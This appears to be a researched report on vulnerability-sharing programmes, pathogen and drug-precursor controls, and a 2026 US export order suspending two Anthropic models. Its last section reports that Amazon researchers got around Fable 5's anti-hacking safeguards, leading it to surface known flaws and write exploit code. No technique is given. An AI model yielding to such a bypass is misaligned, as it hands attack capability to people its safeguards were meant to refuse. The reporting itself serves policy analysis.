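In March 2012 Microsoft patched a critical flaw in Windows, and demonstration code for it appeared online within hours. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who discovered the flaw, recognized some of the code as his own. He had given it to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which pays researchers for flaws and reports them to the software's makers. ZDI denied leaking it. The leaked copy contained markers that Microsoft's security team used, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*, so it had almost certainly passed through Microsoft.

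That May, Microsoft announced in Wee's *MAPP Update* that it had expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, from MAPP for breaking its non-disclosure agreement.

The evidence of a leak from MAPP is strong, because the code pointed to Microsoft and Microsoft publicly named DPTech as the member responsible. The case against DPTech rests on Microsoft's word, since Microsoft did not publish its investigation. HD Moore, who created a widely used security testing tool, said in Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak* that he was surprised Microsoft had found the source at all. DPTech's motive is unknown.

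Microsoft tightened its controls in May 2012 but did not describe the changes. A year later it extended members' notice to three business days to give them more time to prepare and test protections, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Extends MAPP To Incident Responders* (2013). The longer notice also gave any dishonest member more time to misuse the information.

### The 2021 Exchange attacks

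In early 2021, attackers broke into Exchange servers at tens of thousands of organizations. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, and China's foreign ministry replied that China opposes all cyberattacks. The order of events matters in judging whether a MAPP member helped the attackers.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | The earliest attack that investigators have traced |
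| 5 January | DEVCORE, a Taiwanese security company, reports flaws to Microsoft |
| 18 or 23 February | Microsoft notifies some MAPP members (reports differ on the date) |
| 26–27 February | Attackers begin scanning the internet and breaking into servers indiscriminately |
| 2 March | Microsoft releases the patch, a week earlier than planned |

A leak from MAPP could explain the surge in late February, but not the first attacks, which came more than six weeks before the notices. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some tools from this second wave resembled the demonstration code Microsoft had sent to members, according to Security Affairs' *Is there a link between Microsoft Exchange exploits and PoC code*. TechCentral's unnamed sources said Microsoft's inquiry focused on at least two Chinese members.

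The resemblance is fairly good evidence that somebody leaked code, but it doesn't show who. DEVCORE had sent Microsoft its working code in January. If Microsoft based its demonstration on that code, a leak from DEVCORE, Microsoft or a member could explain the resemblance. KrebsOnSecurity noted press reports that Microsoft was investigating how DEVCORE's code had reached the attackers. According to Gizmodo, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside Microsoft.

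Schneier on Security's *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack* quotes the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver on another possibility. The attackers may have known or guessed that a patch was coming and decided to use the flaws widely while they still could. A guess would explain the timing of the surge but not the similar code.

The case against any particular member was therefore circumstantial. Microsoft does not appear to have published a finding.

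Some specialists thought the suspicion alone justified changing MAPP. Security Conversations' *Microsoft should suspend (then rethink) MAPP* (2021) called for suspending the top two tiers immediately. It quotes Ben Hawkes of Google's flaw-hunting team, who believed that early sharing was then helping attackers more than defenders. Katie Moussouris, another security specialist, suggested returning to 24 hours' notice.

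### The 2025 SharePoint attacks

SharePoint is Microsoft software that organizations use to store and share documents. In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated an attack on it at a hacking contest in Berlin and won $100,000. Dustin Childs of ZDI, which ran the contest, told Reuters that Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July (Business Day's *Microsoft probes potential leak in SharePoint hack* (2025)). The patch came out on 8 July.

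Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempted attacks to as early as 7 July and names two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China among the attackers. Childs thought the most likely explanation was that someone in MAPP had used the notices to build the attack.

The notices went out 14 days, five days and one day before the patch, which fits MAPP's tiers. A member that first heard on 7 July would have had only hours to help with an attack that day, so if the leak came from MAPP, a company with earlier notice is a more likely source. Childs knew the case well, but ZDI had also handled the flaw before the patch, so he had an interest in the leak having come from elsewhere.

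It is also plausible that the attackers found the flaw on their own. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable pointed out that a researcher had used Google's AI model Gemini to help reproduce the attack, and that the attackers might have done something similar (Slashdot, *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?*, quoting *The Register*). Reproducing an attack that others have described is easier than finding it from scratch, but it had been public knowledge since the contest in May that SharePoint had a serious flaw.

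Much of the damage came after the patch, which was incomplete. Attackers found a way around it, and the Dutch company Eye Security spotted large-scale attacks on 18 July. By then anyone could have studied the patch and worked out what it had missed. Microsoft had not sent MAPP members any guidance on the two follow-up flaws, so members had none to leak.

Childs found it suspicious that attackers could bypass the patch so soon. Microsoft's account gives less support to that suspicion, because Microsoft linked the 7 July attempts to the original flaws and did not say that those attackers could already bypass the patch.

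The number of victims is also uncertain. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), a Bloomberg report, says the attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies. That figure probably counts servers rather than organizations. Eye Security scanned 27,000 SharePoint servers and found 396 compromised systems at at least 145 organizations in 41 countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Tops Hit List as 396 SharePoint Systems Compromised Globally*. The true number of organizations may be higher, since the count covered only a few days.

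The evidence of a leak is weaker than it was in 2021. It consists mainly of the timing and MAPP's history, and nobody seems to have reported that the attackers' code resembled what members received. In August 2025 a Microsoft spokesman, David Cuddy, would not discuss the investigation's findings and said there were "multiple working theories on the cause". The company does not appear to have published a finding since.

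### China's reporting rule and Microsoft's response

Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies to report software flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The regulations only encourage others to report flaws. Claims Journal overstates the duty by describing it as applying to any company or researcher who identifies a flaw.

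But Chinese companies have good reason to report other flaws too. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business, which had found a serious flaw in a widely used free program. Alibaba had told the program's developers but not promptly told the ministry. A Chinese MAPP member could therefore face pressure to pass on Microsoft's notices even if the law did not clearly require it.

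The rule took effect after the 2012 leak and the attacks on Exchange, so it cannot explain either. But the rule does create a problem that vetting cannot solve, because a company can sign Microsoft's non-disclosure agreement in good faith and still have to obey its government.

In July 2025 Microsoft restricted what it sends to members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, a change Cuddy confirmed in August. These members no longer receive demonstration code. They were instead to get a general written description when the patch was released, although Microsoft's current rules allow them six hours' notice.

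FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that the restriction followed the SharePoint attacks and that Microsoft had suspected Chinese members before. But the restriction doesn't prove that a Chinese member leaked the SharePoint flaws, since Microsoft could have acted as a precaution. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cyberattacks at ETH Zurich, said that suspicions about MAPP had existed for years and that Microsoft probably felt pressure to act.

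At least a dozen members were Chinese, and their customers may now get protection later than other members' customers. Microsoft could also learn less from these companies. In 2019 it named two of them, Qihoo 360 and Tencent, among MAPP's top contributors. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos told TechCentral in 2021 that Microsoft also learns from members in countries at odds with the United States. Restricting these members' access rather than expelling them keeps some of that benefit.

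### Spectre and Meltdown

Most MAPP members hear about a flaw only a few days before the patch. But the embargo on Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in computer processors, lasted seven months. A Google researcher reported them to chipmakers on 1 June 2017. The companies agreed to wait until 9 January 2018 to announce the flaws, which gave chipmakers, operating system developers and large cloud companies time to prepare fixes.

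The companies had to end the embargo and announce the flaws six days early, because outsiders had worked out that something was wrong without needing a leak from anyone in the group. Linux, the free operating system, is developed in public, and people noticed programmers making large, urgent changes to it without a convincing explanation. *The Register* reported on the problem on 2 January, and the companies published the details the next day.

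By then several other research teams had found the same flaws, even though the flaws had been in processors for years. That makes independent discovery easier to believe in the Exchange and SharePoint cases.

The embargo also left out people who needed to know. Smaller cloud companies had to rush to protect their customers after the announcement. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not informed US government cybersecurity officials before the news became public.

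### The linux-distros list

The linux-distros mailing list shares flaws with security teams from organizations that package and distribute versions of Linux, and it limits how long they can keep those flaws secret. Anyone who reports a flaw must accept an embargo of at most 14 days, though the list's managers prefer less than seven, and must then publish the flaw on an open list. A member that has not finished its fix cannot keep extending the deadline.

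Two weeks would not have been long enough for Meltdown, which required deep changes to operating systems. Even for ordinary flaws, the limit covers only part of the time a flaw is kept secret. The Linux kernel's security team advises people not to notify the linux-distros list until developers have accepted a fix, because contacting the list commits the reporter to the deadline. A few developers may therefore know about a flaw for weeks before the 14 days begin. The limit is still useful because it restricts how long many organizations share the secret. There are no comparable public figures for leaks from linux-distros and MAPP.

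### Group size and the chance of a leak

Suppose 100 companies receive secret notices, and each has a 1% chance of leaking one in a given year. If their leaks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 63%. In general, for *n* members that each have a probability *p* of leaking:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

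With ten members instead of 100, the chance falls to just under 10%. Keeping all 100 but cutting each one's risk to 0.1% has almost the same effect. An AI developer that releases a model first to selected cyber defenders can use the same formula.

The 1% figure is only an illustration. MAPP has had one confirmed leak since 2008. If it has averaged 80 members, that is one leak in roughly 1,400 combined years of membership, or about 0.07% per member per year. The rate would be about 0.2% if members were also responsible for leaks in 2021 and 2025. The true rate could be higher, because some leaks may have gone unnoticed.

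The assumption that companies leak independently is even more doubtful. Companies in the same country may have to obey the same government, and hackers may break into several companies through the same software. Suppose the 100 companies fall into ten groups of ten, and the companies in a group either all leak or all keep the secret. Each company still has a 1% chance of leaking, but the chance of at least one leak drops from 63% to just under 10%. Expelling one or two companies from a group would not reduce the risk, because the rest would still leak together.

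We can't work out the chance of a leak from the companies' average risk alone. If 100 companies each have a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak could be anywhere from 1%, if they always leaked together, to 100%, if exactly one of them leaked every year.

Members' risks also differ. Suppose that 90 companies each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and the other ten each have a chance of about 9%. The average is still 1%, and if leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 65%. Without the ten risky companies, it falls to about 9%. This is a good argument for treating some members differently, provided that Microsoft can tell which ones are risky. Microsoft can easily check whether a company has a legal duty to report flaws, but that does not reveal whether the company has poor security or a spy on its staff.

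### Limiting the damage

Microsoft can reduce the risk by telling fewer companies, but the customers of each company it leaves out may go unprotected for longer. Leaving a company out does little harm if it has few customers or builds poor protections, but much more if it protects a whole country's hospitals.

Sending less detail makes a leak less useful to an attacker. Demonstration code is especially risky to share because it saves attackers much of the work of building an attack. But the code also helps honest members, who without it have to guess whether their products will recognize a real attack. A skilled attacker can still learn where to look from a written description, so withholding the code may only delay an attack.

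A shorter window limits how far ahead a leak can put an attacker. An attacker who gets a notice six hours before the patch has at most a six-hour lead over everyone who studies the patch itself, but a two-week lead could be enough to break into many systems. Members still need time to build and test their protections, and Van Horenbeeck said Microsoft set the window according to how quickly they could do this. The right length therefore depends on the flaw, and six hours may be too short for a complicated one.

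Microsoft could also hide a different mark in each member's copy of the demonstration code, like the marks Bloomfield and colleagues discuss for pathogen data. One of TechCentral's sources said Microsoft had used such marks before, though it was unclear whether the February 2021 notices carried them. Marks would discourage leaks by a company that values its membership, but probably not by one acting on its government's orders. An attacker can also remove them by rewriting the code. Even an intact mark shows only whose copy leaked, and that company may have had its copy stolen.

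## Whether these regimes have prevented misuse

Nobody can say how much misuse any of these regimes has prevented. Attacks with the most dangerous materials are so rare that decades could pass without one even if there were no controls. People who are deterred leave no record, because someone who decides not to apply for anthrax doesn't tell the government why he wanted it. The organizations that run the regimes also tend to count their own work, such as inspections and decisions, because that is much easier than counting harm that did not happen.

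### What the pathogen programme measured

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), an audit of the Federal Select Agent Program, shows how hard it is to choose the right measure of success. The two agencies that run the programme, the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, had no joint mission statement or strategic plan and judged their success differently. The CDC's measures included infections among laboratory workers and how quickly inspectors finished their reports, while the Department of Agriculture tracked thefts, losses and releases, and how it processed changes to registrations.

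The agencies tracked infections and thefts, which are outcomes, as well as their own activity. But neither set of measures could show whether the programme had made an attack less likely. Thefts are the closest measure, and officials told GAO that laboratories had reported none since 2003. However, experts GAO consulted said the inventory controls would probably miss the theft of a small sample. If they were right, thefts could have occurred without being reported.

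The experts also thought inspectors spent too much time counting vials. Laboratory staff complained that inspectors even checked whether nicknames such as "Rob" matched registered names such as "Robert". Agriculture officials acknowledged that it is much easier to check for a lock on a door than whether people are working safely. Yet the serious incidents of the preceding years had been safety failures. An earlier audit, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), found that nobody knew how many times laboratories had tried and failed to inactivate a pathogen between 2003 and 2015.

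Investigations do not always establish what happened. According to reports to Congress released by the CDC (2017), laboratories filed 83 reports of possible thefts, losses or releases between February 2003 and the end of 2006. Investigators confirmed no thefts, no losses and five releases, which made seven laboratory workers ill, all of whom recovered. In three other cases, a laboratory could not account for infected mice. Investigators believed that other mice had eaten them or that staff had accidentally sterilized them along with the bedding. That is quite plausible, but the lack of confirmed losses does not prove that there were none.

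Laboratories filed 116 reports in 2008 alone. The increase could mean that accidents had become more common, that more people were doing this work, or that staff had become more willing to report mistakes, and the total doesn't show which.

The agencies later carried out all 11 of GAO's recommendations. By September 2020, according to GAO, they were scheduling inspections using risk scores based on factors such as an organization's size, the agents it held and its past violations. This is a sensible way to decide where to send inspectors, but a laboratory's past violations may reveal little about whether one of its scientists will steal a culture.

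### Twenty-three years without a known attack

There is no publicly known attack with material from a registered US laboratory between 2003, when the present rules took effect, and the end of 2025. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how much a record like this can prove. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate of *r* a year, then:

chance of no attacks in *n* years = e<sup>−*rn*</sup>

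This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/*n*. For 23 years, the limit is about 0.13 attacks a year, or one every eight years. The record is therefore good evidence against a higher rate, but the rate could still be above zero.

The rate before 2003 may have been lower than that limit. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon poisoned 751 people with salmonella, and in 2001 somebody mailed the anthrax letters. Two attacks in about 20 years is a rate of 0.1 a year. If the new rules had no effect and that rate continued, the chance of 23 years without an attack would be e<sup>−2.3</sup>, or about one in ten.

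A one-in-ten chance is mild evidence that something improved. A regime that stopped every attack would always produce a quiet period this long, and one that stopped half of them would do so about a third of the time. We can't tell from the record which of these we have, or rule out a regime that does nothing. If the rate of attacks without an effective regime stayed at 0.1 a year, the quiet period would have to last 30 years, until the end of 2032, before the chance of seeing it under a regime that does nothing fell to 5%.

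The calculation also depends heavily on which attacks we count. Salmonella is not a select agent, so the present rules were designed to prevent only one of the two attacks, the 2001 letters. Counting only the letters halves the earlier rate and raises the chance of 23 years without an attack to about one in three. Twelve people at a Dallas hospital laboratory fell ill in 1996 after someone poisoned them with bacteria matching the laboratory's own stock. Those bacteria are not select agents either, but counting all three attacks lowers the chance to about one in thirty.

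A count that uses broad criteria for the years before 2003 should use the same criteria for the years after. The later count would include the letters containing ricin, a select agent, that people mailed to the White House in 2013 and 2020. The convicted senders had made the toxin themselves, so these cases are not evidence against registered laboratories, but they show that people still attempted attacks.

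Two attacks are also too few to establish the earlier rate. If the rate never changed, whatever it was, the chance that both attacks would fall in the first 20 of the 43 years is (20/43)<sup>2</sup>, or about 22%. Even this makes the rules look better than it should, because Congress passed them in response to the 2001 letters, and a period that ends with an attack will tend to look worse than the one that follows, whatever Congress does. Police and intelligence agencies also focused far more on terrorism after 2001, so the register would not be the only cause of any real fall in the rate.

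We can also apply the rule of three to person-years instead of calendar years. If an average of about 10,000 people have had approved access since 2003, that makes roughly 230,000 person-years, and the upper limit on the rate is about one attack per 77,000 person-years. That is reassuringly low, but we don't know whether the rate is any higher among similar scientists who never had a security check.

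### Better and worse kinds of evidence

People cite several kinds of evidence for these regimes, including a lack of known misuse. The table ranks them from most to least useful for judging whether a regime prevents misuse.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in harm after a sudden new control | Whether harm fell, and for how long | The harm must be common enough to count |
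| Covert tests | How often a false applicant gets in | They do not cover misuse by genuine users |
| Investigations of known misuse | Where the controls failed | They cannot show how often failures occur |
| A period with no known misuse | An upper limit on the rate | A useless regime can have one too |
| Refused applications | That some applicants did not qualify | Most may have meant no harm |
| Counts of inspections and approvals | That staff were working | They may have no connection to harm |

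Refusals are weak evidence that a regime has prevented misuse, because a refused applicant may have been harmless, and a dangerous one may have gone elsewhere. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program refused some people access and notified the FBI of 14 matters for possible investigation. The programme would have to follow each refusal and notification to its outcome to learn whether any of them prevented misuse.

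Covert tests are much better, because the testers know that the applicant is false. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a test of the licensing rules for radioactive materials, which hospitals and industry use but a terrorist could put in a "dirty bomb". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues the licences in some states, and state officials issue them in the other 37. Investigators applied for licences for three fictitious companies and obtained one.

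Three tests are too few to estimate the true success rate precisely. With one success, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. By the rule of three, regulators would have to refuse about 60 false applicants in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 would get in.

Still, three tests were enough to find a likely cause. White (2016), on the NRC's blog, explained that officials had skipped some required steps in the case that failed and followed all of them in the other two. This suggests that the written procedure was fairly good and that the problem was how people applied it, which a count of licences issued could not have shown. Regulators revoked the licence and warned manufacturers and distributors.

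In a test described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators bought a dangerous quantity of radioactive material from two vendors without a genuine licence. They refused delivery, so the material went back to the sellers. We cannot calculate a success rate because the number of vendors they tried is not public.

Good evidence does not always lead to a remedy. The NRC agreed with the main recommendation from the 2022 test and drafted a rule, but its commissioners could not reach a decision on it in March 2024. Two years later, according to GAO, they had taken no further action.

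A regime could pass every covert test and still fail to stop authorized people from misusing their access. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker was a genuine anthrax researcher who would have passed any test of whether applicants were who they claimed to be.

### The 1995 methamphetamine shortage

Researchers can measure prevention more directly when harm is common. Illegal drugs send thousands of people to hospital every year, so a sudden change in supply should appear in hospital records. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine precursors by closing major suppliers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compared prices, hospital records and arrests before and after the closures.

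| Measure | Largest change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

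Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%. These changes are hard to explain as a coincidence, since they happened at the same time and showed up in data from separate sources, including hospitals and the police. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime.

The closures may not explain the whole effect. According to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, the DEA and foreign officials blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of ephedrine, one of the main precursors, over 18 months ending in 1995. The study is therefore stronger evidence that restricting precursors can work than that closing those particular suppliers worked.

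The DEA seems not to have known how well its policy had worked. *Unnecessary Epidemic*, a newspaper series reposted by the Media Awareness Project, says that federal officials were unaware of the extent of their success until then. If officials could overlook a 50% fall in hospital admissions, they would have little chance of noticing a small fall in something as rare as bioterrorism. Pollack's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* remarks that real evidence about attempts to restrict the supply of illegal drugs is rare.

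The success may also be hard to repeat. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia, who attributed it to a "highly concentrated input supply market". They doubted that the approach would work as well for cocaine or heroin, whose supply is less centralized. Export controls on chipmaking machines also benefit from concentrated supply.

### Displacement and delay

The methamphetamine market recovered because traffickers found other supplies. According to the abstract of a DEA paper, *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control 1990s*, they switched to substitute precursors and diverted shipments from domestic and foreign distributors.

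The effects of later rules are more disputed. Some states began to require a prescription for cold medicines that contain a methamphetamine precursor. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker concluded that these laws can reduce the number of small laboratories, but they found no effect on the price of methamphetamine and thought production might move to other states. In a working paper, D'Este suggested that limits on over-the-counter sales had curbed both the epidemic and related crime. Both findings could be right if small local laboratories cause crime that more distant suppliers do not.

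Foreign producers eventually supplied a better product. *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* describes Mexican methamphetamine as cheaper and purer than the stimulants it replaced, and reports that US overdose deaths involving psychostimulants rose by 625% between 2012 and 2019. Methamphetamine seizures in Pennsylvania rose by 1,500% between 2008 and 2023, according to *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time*. Seizures also depend on how hard the police look, but there was clearly no lasting shortage.

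The 1995 effort kept some people from going to hospital when they otherwise would have, even if the drug later became easier to get. If hospital admissions fell by 50% at once and then returned steadily to normal over 18 months, the average reduction would be 25%, and the admissions avoided would equal about four and a half months of ordinary admissions.

Displacement to a less dangerous source also leaves part of a regime's benefit intact. Suppose a regime turns away 100 people, each of whom would have had a 10% chance of causing harm. Without the regime, we would expect ten harmful incidents. If 60 of them turn to another source that gives them only a 5% chance, and the other 40 give up, we would expect three, so the regime would have prevented seven. But if all 100 find a source that is equally dangerous, the regime prevents nothing, and if that source is more dangerous, the regime increases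 the harm.

The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. Keeping a virus from a terrorist for six months could be very useful if scientists are about to finish a vaccine or police are already watching him. Otherwise, the attack may just happen six months later. Encryption controls gave intelligence agencies more time to read foreign messages, but only from targets that had not switched to products made abroad.

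Unlike a lone terrorist, drug traffickers also have regular customers, money and an incentive to replace a lost supplier quickly. A would-be poisoner may have only one promising source and give up when it fails. This is a good reason to think that access controls could have a longer effect on rare attacks than on drugs, but the attacks are so rare that this conjecture is almost impossible to test.

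### How good is the case for these regimes?

There is a respectable case for these regimes even without proof that attacks have fallen. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris bought plague bacteria by lying to a supplier about his laboratory. Today he would also have to deceive federal inspectors and pass an FBI check, or find another source. Those risks will deter some people, and others will make mistakes while trying to get around the controls.

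The register also helps investigators identify a culprit. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, its database now covers registered laboratories, the strains they hold and the people with access to them, which is much more than the FBI had in 2001. An insider who knows this may be deterred by the risk of being caught. If he attacks anyway, the database could help the FBI find him before he attacks again.

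The rules also allow officials to act before anybody is hurt. Prosecutors could now charge someone like Harris for possessing plague without a legitimate reason, even without proof that he planned an attack. Regulators can also intervene after an accident, as they did in 2008 when a cow tested positive for brucellosis in a healthy herd next to a laboratory's research animals. The agencies suspended the laboratory's research, and the Agriculture Department fined it $425,000, according to the CDC.

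The critics' best argument is that these rules mostly burden people who would never attack anyone. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 letters already had approved access, and the people who mailed ricin did not need to get it from a laboratory. The rules have also held back legitimate work. One laboratory told GAO that it had lost a grant because the programme took more than a year to approve a change to its registration.

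A regime can also direct attention to the wrong danger. Time that inspectors spend counting vials is unavailable for checking whether workers could infect themselves, and accidental infections are much better documented than thefts. Enforcement may also be uneven. From 2003 to 2016 the programme suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of which belonged to a federal laboratory. Federal laboratories may have behaved better, but the programme was at the time also inspecting laboratories that belonged to its own parent agencies, so it is reasonable to suspect leniency.

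Both sides are partly right, but about different rules. The case for a register and a ban on unjustified possession is fairly strong, because both help investigators even if they deter nobody. The case for ever stricter entry checks is much weaker, because they are justified only if they keep out people who would have done harm, and there is hardly any evidence that they do.

### What to record from the first day

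Much of this uncertainty was avoidable. Nobody can go back and measure how easily an impostor could have obtained anthrax in 1990, or ask the scientists who changed fields in 2003 what they had planned to study. The people who set up a new regime can collect better evidence if they start before the rules take effect. They should record:

- how often misuse occurred before the regime began, using a definition that they will keep afterwards
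- whether each person who misused the controlled thing lied to get access, already had approval, or got it from somewhere else
- what happened after each refusal, suspension or referral to the police, as far as privacy law allows
- near misses and minor breaches, with a promise not to punish people who report their own honest mistakes promptly
- how difficult and expensive it is to get the same thing elsewhere, since a rising price may be the first sign that a control is working
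- the results of regular covert tests, including the number of attempts.

The covert tests should include honest applicants as well as impostors. A tester could submit a real project from a small college or an unfamiliar country and see how long approval takes. This would measure wrongful exclusion and wrongful admission by the same method, making it harder for officials to improve one score by quietly worsening the other.

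Introducing the rules in stages would also help. If half of the eligible institutions, chosen at random, start six months before the rest, researchers can compare the two groups. They probably could not measure an effect on attacks, but they could measure delays, abandoned projects and minor breaches, which are common enough to count. The provider of a hosted service could do this with little extra work because it already logs what users request. Regulators may reasonably refuse to wait if the danger is immediate, but they should then record the date of every change and continue the existing measurements, so that researchers can later compare outcomes before and after each change, as Dobkin and Nicosia did.

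## The 2026 export order on two AI models

The US government first extended export controls to AI models in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Earlier controls had covered the chips used to train AI. The new Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, released on 13 January according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), added the weights of the most advanced models.

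The rule exempted open-weight models and covered closed weights, which the developer keeps private, only if training had taken at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could export these weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

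The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect. BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, though Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of not enforcing it. The rule would have barely affected ordinary users of a hosted model, because the weights stay on the provider's computers. The June 2026 order, by contrast, restricted use of the model itself.

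### Two models and a letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both were versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive personally warned the Treasury Secretary, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). A US official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the models but failed to persuade it.

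At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreign nationals living in the United States, except permanent residents, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

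Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organizations, as Anthropic restored access |
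| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organizations |

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos to organizations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. It also let Anthropic's foreign staff use the model. The list covered more than 100 companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable the next day.

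### An order to one company

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a specific company that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS can send one privately, and it takes effect without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

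The letter required the same kind of licence for every foreign person in the world, including British hospitals and Russian military intelligence. Lutnick cited two legal powers for this. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for that concern, but says nobody had ever used these grounds to require a licence so broadly.

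### Whether a question to a model is an export

Using a hosted model may not be an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any access to the model.

The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But users never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor, points out that some of those employees might be the people the company needed to repair its safeguards.

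A dangerous answer might also count as an export. The rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and a model could conceivably supply some. But Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any kind of answer. It also did not identify which controlled items the answers would help someone make, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

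Access alone is the hardest activity to bring under the export rules. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release of it.

The government's best reply may be that a user can get something close to the technology without seeing the weights, by asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that people can also, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to source code, and the deemed export rule still exempts object code.

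In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS did not already have that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about powers officials may already have.

No court has settled the question in this case. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Anthropic negotiated rather than sued. Bernstein's encryption case also ended without a binding appeals ruling.

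### The reported weakness in Fable's safeguards

Lutnick gave no reason for the order in his letter. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, said that the bypass made it possible to operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable.

Anthropic described a much less serious problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique had revealed a few minor, known software flaws. It added that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass.

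After reviewing Amazon's report with the government, Anthropic said that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, but so had every other model Anthropic tried, at least eight in all.

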